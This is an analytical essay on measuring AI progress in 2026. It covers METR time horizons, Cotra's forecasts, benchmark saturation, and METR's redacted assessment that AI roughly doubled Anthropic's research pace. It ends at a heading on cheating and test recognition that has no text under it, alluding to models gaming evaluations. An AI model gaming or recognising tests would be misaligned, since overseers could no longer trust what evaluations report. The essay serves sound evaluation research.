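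The table shows no real gap between companies in the summer of 2025. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic released Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 within about a month of one another, and their horizons on the original suite ranged from 109 to 138 minutes. Changing the testing software alone can shift a model's horizon by more than that. When METR changed the program that runs its agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of this was chance, but METR found that o3 did significantly better under the old program.

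Release dates account for much of the rest. On the enlarged suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon 50% longer than GPT-5's, but it came out three and a half months later. At one doubling every 131 days, the best model by then should have had a horizon about 80% longer than GPT-5's.

The evidence for an Anthropic lead seems stronger that winter. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within a week of each other, with horizons of 173 and 289 minutes on the original suite. In February 2026 METR published results for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, and *AGI Progress Journal* recorded them as 390 and 870 minutes. METR then corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered Opus 4.6's figure to about 12 hours. Taken at face value, these gaps put Anthropic three to five months ahead on METR's tasks. But the uncertainty intervals are wide, and the one for Opus 4.6 extends down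 to 5.3 hours, below GPT-5.3-Codex's 6.5 hours (390 minutes).

The record also has gaps, so a company can appear to fall behind simply because METR has not tested its latest model. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable models, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon.

### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest measured horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that pace the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra chose a higher figure because growth might have sped up. She thought there was a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

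METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours in February, then corrected it to about 12 in early March. Even the lower figure was half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, with more than ten months to go, and in March she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that, of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

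By November the measured figure was about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, it is well above Cotra's January median and at the edge of the range she thought most likely. Her March guess now looks too high. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and The Information named GPT-6 Astra as one example of such a model, not necessarily the best.

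Most of Cotra's January error came from the choice of trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late November 2025. From that starting point, the long-run average, a doubling every 196 days, gives 22 hours at the end of 2026. The trend fitted to models since 2023 doubles every 131 days and gives 45 hours, while the trend fitted from 2024 doubles every 89 days and gives 122 hours. The trend since 2023 has done best so far. The long-run average included years of slower growth, and the trend from 2024 covered too short a period to be reliable.

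Forecasters do not always guess too low. Before 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which could have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

### Other tests and real work

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

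This is the strongest evidence that agents have improved on more than METR's kind of task. Clients had paid for the projects, and the work had to do more than pass a set of automatic checks. The pace is hard to compare with METR's, however, because a percentage score has a ceiling. The score rose 16-fold in 13 months, which is four doublings, but from 41.3% it can double only once more.

Britain's AI Security Institute has measured the length of hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it estimated that the length of task models can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. Models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The eight-month doubling time is closer to METR's long-run average than to its recent figures, but the estimate predates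 the 2026 models. The institute later warned that tests with small computing budgets understate what models can do, so the estimate may also have understated the growth rate at the time.

Data from inside the companies look much less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their models' performance on real internal work. Naam's extrapolation of METR's trend put the longest 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam used only the models the two companies had reported on, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

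The gap in level is believable, since METR itself accepts that agents do worse on messy work, but its size is doubtful. Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. METR never measured it, and 80% horizons are very sensitive to statistical choices. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if a quarter were, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

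Naam's claim about growth matters more, because it suggests that the trend itself does not carry over to real work. But the claim so far rests mainly on four months of data from one company, and the Remote Labor Index suggests the opposite. Both could be right if agents are improving quickly at self-contained projects and slowly at work that depends on knowing a company's code and plans.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) offers a little support for that reading. Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index. A pass-or-fail test like this shows that the models still fall short, but not how quickly they are approaching the standard.

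### Whether "exponential" describes ability or the scale

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that such figures cannot show whether AI is improving exponentially. That would take a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming, and no measure of AI ability has this property. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but Lewis argues that it does not show how much better, because at any point on any benchmark a small gain in score could be a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. For example, an AI's first few scientific breakthroughs would change the world, and raising its success rate afterwards would matter much less.

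The same results can look like explosive or steady progress, depending on whether they are reported as successes or failures. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's success rate rose 16-fold between October 2025 and November 2026, while its failure rate fell by two fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%.

Time horizons have a similar ambiguity. In METR's formula, an agent's chance of success depends on the logarithm of its horizon, so each doubling has the same effect on the odds. Horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours grow exponentially when measured in hours but linearly when counted in doublings (0, 1, 2 and 3). A model's results on the tasks can't show which measure is better. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so even doublings are not equal steps in difficulty.

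A similar problem may arise with much longer tasks. Cotra points out that a month-long software project divides fairly well into smaller pieces, whereas an hour of debugging can't usefully be split among several people. If long projects were just bundles of shorter ones, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to do projects of any size, and its time horizon would rise sharply with little further gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

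The best reply to Lewis's objection is that hours are equal units of human work, even if they are not equal units of ability. A ten-hour job takes ten times as much of an expert's time as a one-hour job and costs an employer about ten times as much. METR reports that the length of the longest task agents can do at 50% success doubles every few months. That is a claim about task length, so it can be true even if nobody finds a proper scale for ability. Lewis's objection has more force against Epoch AI's capability index, which, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is not tied to anything outside the test.

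The exponential growth is also a finding rather than an assumption of METR's method, which estimates each model's horizon without using its release date. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises faster than any exponential, to the horizons of models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse than an exponential. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but do not dispute the exponential growth.

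The uneven difficulty of short tasks does not explain the acceleration either. Models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range of task lengths between early 2023 and early 2025. After they left that range, the doubling time fell from 5.6 months to 3.7. It should have risen if easy gains within the range had caused the acceleration.

Lewis's objection rules out a common reading of the chart, that an agent with a ten-hour horizon is ten times as capable, useful or dangerous as one with a one-hour horizon. The better agent's advantage in a programmer's job depends on how much of that job consists of tasks that take between one and ten hours. But the chart can still be used to predict when agents will manage a 100-hour task, even if it doesn't measure ability in equal units, as long as the relation between release dates and horizons stays as regular as it has been.

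## Whether progress has sped up inside Anthropic

METR's time horizons show that agents improved faster in 2025 than in earlier years, but not why. One possible cause is that AI companies now use their own agents to build better ones. METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic broadly agrees, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

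### Fast growth and acceleration

A time horizon that keeps doubling every four months is growing fast, but its growth rate is constant. Growth accelerates only when the rate itself rises, for instance when the doubling time falls from four months to two. Anyone who plans by the old trend will then expect new abilities later than they arrive.

Combined figures can accelerate even when none of their parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Studying a single company, as METR did, avoids this problem, although a company's mix of models can also change.

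Showing that AI caused an acceleration is even harder. A company might also speed up because it hires faster, buys more computing power or has a run of good ideas. To attribute the speedup to AI, an assessor has to estimate how fast the company would be moving without AI, which nobody can observe.

### One score from many benchmarks

To see whether the rate had risen, METR needed a scale that covered models from early 2024 as well as the newest ones. Few single benchmarks do, so METR used a capability index, which combines many of them. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that

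expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The curve has the same shape as the one METR uses for time horizons, but it doesn't use human working time. A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores at once.

Suppose three benchmarks have difficulties of 100, 120 and 140, and *a* is 0.1 for each. A model with an ability of 120 should then score 88%, 50% and 12%, and one with an ability of 130 should score 95%, 73% and 27%. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model took the easy and middle benchmarks and a new one took the middle and hard benchmarks, their scores on the middle one make the two models comparable.

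Anthropic keeps AECI, an internal version of Epoch AI's index. It covers models that Anthropic has not released, which Epoch AI cannot test. But Anthropic runs the tests itself, and nobody outside the company can repeat them on an unreleased model.

As dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform*, a straight line on an index like this already means exponential growth in time horizons. Acceleration appears as a steeper line. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, as METR estimates, the index used to rise by about 15 points a year.

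Lewis's objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units matters more for acceleration than it did for growth. If a point near the top of the index represents less real improvement than a point near the bottom, steady progress will look like acceleration.

### METR's estimate

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so its scores for them come from Anthropic.

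In METR's main analysis, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no acceleration, but according to Brinsa it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about the scale. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores therefore support some acceleration, but they aren't enough on their own to establish that the rate doubled.

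The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to progress at Anthropic.

Time horizons don't show a doubling in the pace of progress either. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, time horizons were growing at close to their 2025 pace. The update covers only public models, and unreleased models matter most for this question. Still, if the whole industry had doubled its pace, some of that should have been visible by November.

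Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and results that a program or another model can grade. The team would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. The judgment rests partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is one sign that the unpublished evidence matters. According to Benzinga (2026), the public version stated that AI had made research at the company significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR staff also read a private version for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just under two. Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, but thought its estimate was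 more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In a passage quoted by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference between just under two and less than two is small, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold.

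According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the result also surprised METR's team, which had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This makes it less likely that METR simply found what it expected to find.

### A jump or a faster trend

Much of the rise in AECI came with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had by April 2026. If this was a one-time jump, perhaps because Mythos Preview was a larger kind of model, progress may since have returned to its old pace. A straight line fitted to the whole year's data would then show an acceleration that had already ended.

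The public models alone allow that reading, as Mowshowitz concedes, but the unreleased ones make it harder to defend. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9, and that METR wrote that they "make a permanent slope change look more plausible than a one-time jump".

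Progress could also have both jumped once and sped up afterwards. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new straight line, the line was 1.63 times as steep as before and matched the data quite well. When dprkay started the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, the factor was 1.69. On this view, Anthropic did accelerate, but part of the apparent doubling comes from a one-off gain. dprkay guesses that the factor was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2, but the error bars are wide enough that dprkay does not rule out pure noise.

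METR also lists Anthropic's unusually slow progress before the autumn of 2025 among the reasons why the true acceleration could be smaller than its estimate.

The scores also don't show whether the rate is still rising. METR found no clear evidence in AECI that each increase in speed leads to another, but Zinner quotes METR as saying it has seen other evidence, which Anthropic redacted, that makes this more plausible. Whether the rate is still rising matters a lot for forecasts, because a company that progresses at a steady double pace will make two years' worth of progress next year, while one that keeps accelerating will make more.

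### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be speeding progress up by a factor of about 1.7. The 80% figure is much less alarming if the pace has risen by a factor of only 1.3, because AI would then be speeding progress up by less than a quarter.

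METR could not publish most of its reasons for its 80% figure. The public evidence supports roughly this argument: Progress has sped up and stayed fast, and other drivers of progress, such as computing power and staff, have not grown quickly enough to explain it. AI makes Anthropic's researchers much more productive, and this leads to better models instead of a longer queue for computing power. AI is therefore the most likely remaining cause.

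METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute has been growing for years, so it would explain faster progress only if its growth had sped up. METR saw Anthropic's figures, which makes this the best-supported step in the argument. But this step covers only training, and Zinner observes that Anthropic also uses compute to run agents and experiments. A company can also shift training compute towards reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace of the whole industry largely to scaling up reinforcement learning. METR had data on compute for each kind of training, so it could examine this possibility, but outsiders can't see what it found.

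Some people at Anthropic favour hiring as the explanation for the acceleration. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and another named it as one of the two biggest. The number of capabilities researchers may be growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year, by dprkay's guess. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so the earlier rate of progress already reflects steady hiring. Hiring explains the acceleration only if it sped up or the recent hires were unusually good. METR had headcount data and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A third researcher favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

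Better scores could also come from training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. As with hiring, this would explain an acceleration only if Anthropic had begun to do more of it. METR cannot rule that out from scores alone, and it warns that the gains may not extend to messy work. dprkay points to a possible bias in the other direction, which is that benchmark designers keep adjusting their tests to suit the latest models. This may produce straight lines on an index and hide a real acceleration.

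The timing is evidence against the claim that AI started the acceleration. Training a model takes months, and researchers need time to learn how to use a new tool, so a model that became available in late 2025 could have contributed little to the models released that winter. METR accepts that other factors probably played a large part then. Its 80% figure is for October 2026, when AI may have been sustaining a faster pace that began for other reasons.

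There is plenty of evidence that AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but it is hard to say how much. One of them told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that implementation now took almost no time. Another described giving ten ideas at a time to an internal agent system to see which worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated an average speed-up of about 12 times from the best internal model.

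METR had good reason to treat the polls as very loose evidence. In May 2026 it reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk (METR, 2026). The sample was small, the wording was flawed and the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that such answers can be badly calibrated. Experiments have not settled the matter. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in an early 2025 trial. They then began a new trial with better tools, but more and more programmers refused to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. Those who benefit most from AI probably stayed away, so the trial is likely to understate AI's effect.

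Cotra (2026) calculates, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, how large the effect on researchers would have to be. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.) Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Let *k* be the old growth rate of compute and *s* that of algorithms, so total progress was *k* + *s*. If the total doubles while compute keeps growing at *k*, algorithms have to contribute *k* + 2*s*, which is 2 + *k*/*s* times their old rate. That factor is 3 if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because AI may not explain the whole acceleration.

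Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so if computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling progress takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra guesses that after several months at the faster pace, AI would need to make researchers about 10 times as fast to maintain it.

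Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 in the staff polls. The match is weak support, because the result depends heavily on how much extra labour is assumed to speed up progress. If progress rose with labour to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling progress would take less than 5 times as much labour, while at 0.3 it would take almost 40 times as much. Cotra also regards the figure of 10 as very uncertain.

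The calculation is more useful as a test of consistency. Someone who doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers several times faster should also doubt that AI has doubled the company's progress. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a fourfold speed-up very unlikely, where fourfold means that AI helps as much as if every technical employee could work four hours in each hour. Anthropic has stronger models now, but a rise from well under fourfold in April to about tenfold in October would have been very steep.

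Faster research leads to better models only if nothing else holds the work back. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. For now, AI mainly helps people do research. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

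The public evidence makes it likely that AI contributes to the acceleration. It does not justify putting AI's share as high as 80%, a figure METR itself calls a guess. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose where a finding depended on hidden evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't check why METR settled on a factor of about 2 when the published analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, or how it arrived at 80%. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

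The assessment relied heavily on that judgment. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's with significant uncertainty, so another expert might have read the same data differently. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

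Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could speed up other AI developers. This is a commercial interest, but it is also a safety argument, because a report on dangerously fast progress would do harm if competitors learned from it how to go faster. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not exist without them. That is reasonable, since METR saw internal data that no company would have published. The redacted explanation had nothing to do with AI, which also suggests that Anthropic was not simply hiding whatever looked most alarming.

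The argument for secrecy is weaker when the reader is a public body that can keep the material confidential. In a letter of 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted report. White conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material but did not rule out sharing it in confidence. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

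Byrne is right that an argument against publishing the report doesn't rule out sharing it confidentially. Still, every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and members of parliament would need technical help to judge ambiguous training data. A second independent assessor with the same access could check METR's reading of the evidence more thoroughly, but Byrne asked only for a confidential copy of the report by 11 December.

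## When tests become too easy for the newest models

A test is saturated when it is so easy that it can't distinguish between the strongest models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, while a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. A benchmark can rank models only while their scores fall between these extremes, and models now improve so quickly that this period is short.

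MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics, became too easy for the newest models in about five years. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the exam came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much more than 93% without cheating. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences between them could be random noise. AI companies have stopped reporting the score.

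METR's time horizon has no maximum, so it saturates differently. The estimate can keep rising, but its uncertainty grows until the number means little.

### How a few failures set the horizon

METR finds an agent's limit by comparing the tasks it completes with the tasks it fails. If the agent completes nearly every task, the few it fails determine the result.

Suppose a suite's 20 longest tasks take 16 hours each, and success falls with length as gradually as it did for GPT-5. Judging by these tasks alone, an agent that fails 10 of them has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and one that fails 9 has a horizon of about 20 hours. An agent that fails 2 has a horizon of about 230 hours, and one that fails 1 has a horizon of about 570 hours. One task therefore changes the estimate by about a quarter in the middle of the range and by a factor of two and a half near the top. If the agent fails none, these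 tasks put no upper limit on its horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this situation in February 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had plenty of shorter tasks to show that the horizon was not very low, but the model had failed every attempt on only five of METR's 19 longest software tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours. His colleague David Rein wrote that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

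In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. On the same day it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The longest of those tasks take people about 30 hours, roughly twice that limit.

The published intervals also leave out some of the error. METR treats its human completion times as exact, and when ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals became 14% wider. With a saturated suite, errors in the human times probably inflate the highest horizons at 50% reliability but lower the horizons at 80%. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry suggested that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though the right correction could be anything from zero to 50%.

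A different set of tasks can give a narrower interval but still leave a model's time horizon uncertain. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours, with an interval from 21.6 to 62.4. But it puts GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, four times METR's figure, even though GPT-5 was well within the range of METR's suite. The choice of tasks can therefore change a horizon by more than the interval suggests, even when the model has not saturated the tests. The two suites agree more closely on the pace of improvement, with WeirdML horizons doubling about every five months.

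### The price of longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, which METR did in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly by changing task descriptions or estimates of how long the tasks take people. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the results more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one.

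METR had measured how long people take on 6 of the 14 long tasks in the old suite, but on only 5 of the 31 in the new one. Adding tasks reduces the error from a small sample, but it doesn't correct a consistent error in METR's estimates of the times it didn't measure. The extra precision also didn't last. Three weeks after releasing the new suite on 29 January, METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6 with a range whose upper end was 5.5 times the central estimate.

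Measuring human times for much longer tasks would be expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR counts only successful attempts, and people succeeded in about half of their attempts at the original tasks. At that rate, getting two successful times for each of 20 such tasks would take about 80 attempts and $640,000 in wages, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

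Time may be a harder limit than money. Lee expects METR to struggle to find experienced programmers for tasks that last several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs. A 160-hour attempt takes four working weeks. If the longest time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by almost a fifth in that time.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this is a general problem, because tests that models can't pass cost more to make as the models improve. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. As an example of what a developer can do without such a test, the essay describes how Anthropic asked some of its own researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. They said no. They may well have been right, but METR's criticism of an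 Anthropic staff survey in May shows that such answers prove little.

In March, Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could create enough similar new software tasks to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. She pointed out that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run). Both were imperfect, but writing them would have taken a person working alone weeks or months.

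Projects like these suggest that testers could build long tests more cheaply by choosing tasks that take a long time to do but are easy to check. Epoch AI and METR did this in MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks agents to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. Testers can check the copy by comparing its behaviour with the original's. METR reported that by mid-2026 agents could complete versions of this task that would take people weeks. But METR also found that agents are strongest on work where progress is easy to check, such as recreating existing programs. A suite of such tasks would measure very long horizons, but only for a narrow kind of work.

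### Assessing a model without an upper limit

METR still had to assess new models when its test suite had become too easy for them. In June, it could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

Mythos 5's mistakes were still informative. It sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. On the available evidence, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment comes more from experts' reading of the model's work than from a score.

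METR relied more on the developer for its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it based mainly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). That information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had access to the model and its reasoning for ten working days, during which it ran a few tests of its own. In one, Sunlight, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

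In its next assessment, in November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", referring to an earlier Anthropic model. It based this mainly on the speedrun and on what Anthropic had told it. A speedrun suits a very strong model better than a pass-or-fail task does, because there is no maximum score and a better model can always be a little faster. But it is a single task, and a faster time can't be converted into hours of human work, so it doesn't show where the model belongs on METR's chart.

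Even without saturation, evaluators would have reason to ask a developer for information. Anthropic knows how its staff use a model and where it falls short for them, which no outside test would reveal. But if METR's own tests no longer separate one model from the next, METR has fewer ways to check what Anthropic tells it. Anthropic could also review and edit both the September and November summaries before METR signed off on them. METR disclosed this, and said that it had worked under an unpaid agreement.

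### The November 2026 suite

The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November was METR's main attempt to get past the limit of the old suite. They tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research, which they describe in their title as "getting harder to measure." They added much longer tasks and open-ended tasks whose results no program can check.

The longer tasks let METR again report horizons well above 16 hours. It found week-long horizons, which show that agents had not plateaued when the old suite stopped giving reliable measurements. Lee had asked in April whether that winter's apparent acceleration was real or a statistical accident, and the new results make an accident less likely.

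The difficulty of these tasks is less certain than the results may suggest. According to Faisal, METR acknowledges that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Errors in these estimates would affect both the measured horizons and their growth rate. If the longest horizon rose from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours in a year, it doubled about every four months. If the tasks that METR rated at 40 hours would take people only 20, it doubled about every six months. An error of that size is plausible for work that few people have been timed on.

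The update includes robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended in October reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite adds longer tasks. Such plots can show whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On the old suite, longer tasks were not harder for AI in the range from 2 to 30 minutes, and the same could be true in the range from one to four weeks.

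METR also wanted to know how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that depends on judgment. This matters for AI research, where researchers must decide which questions are worth months of effort. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to such decisions because success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

News reports give seemingly conflicting accounts of the tests that AI models designed for METR. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal reported that none was good enough for METR to use. Yet both also reported that METR called Claude Opus 5.5's level "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar."

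The statements are compatible if the bar was lower than METR's standard for adopting a design, or if a borderline rating was not enough for adoption. The safest reading is that no model has yet designed a test METR would run, but that the best designs have improved from plainly inadequate to nearly acceptable within a year. The ratings are therefore more informative than the headline that every model failed, but they cannot give a rate of improvement, because nobody knows how large the step is from "clearly below" to "borderline above", or how far above the bar a useful design would be.

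METR set too few judgment tasks to support a forecast. Matt Putz of METR said such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends to remain hard to establish. Adding more tasks would help, but METR's staff would have to read and score every answer and might disagree about what counts as good.

The old suite was therefore too easy for the best models, while much ordinary work, such as the staff assignments Hong gave them at Epoch AI, was still too hard. When a test is saturated, it no longer has questions that the best models find difficult, but those models may not have mastered the job the test was meant to represent.

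### Cheating and test recognition

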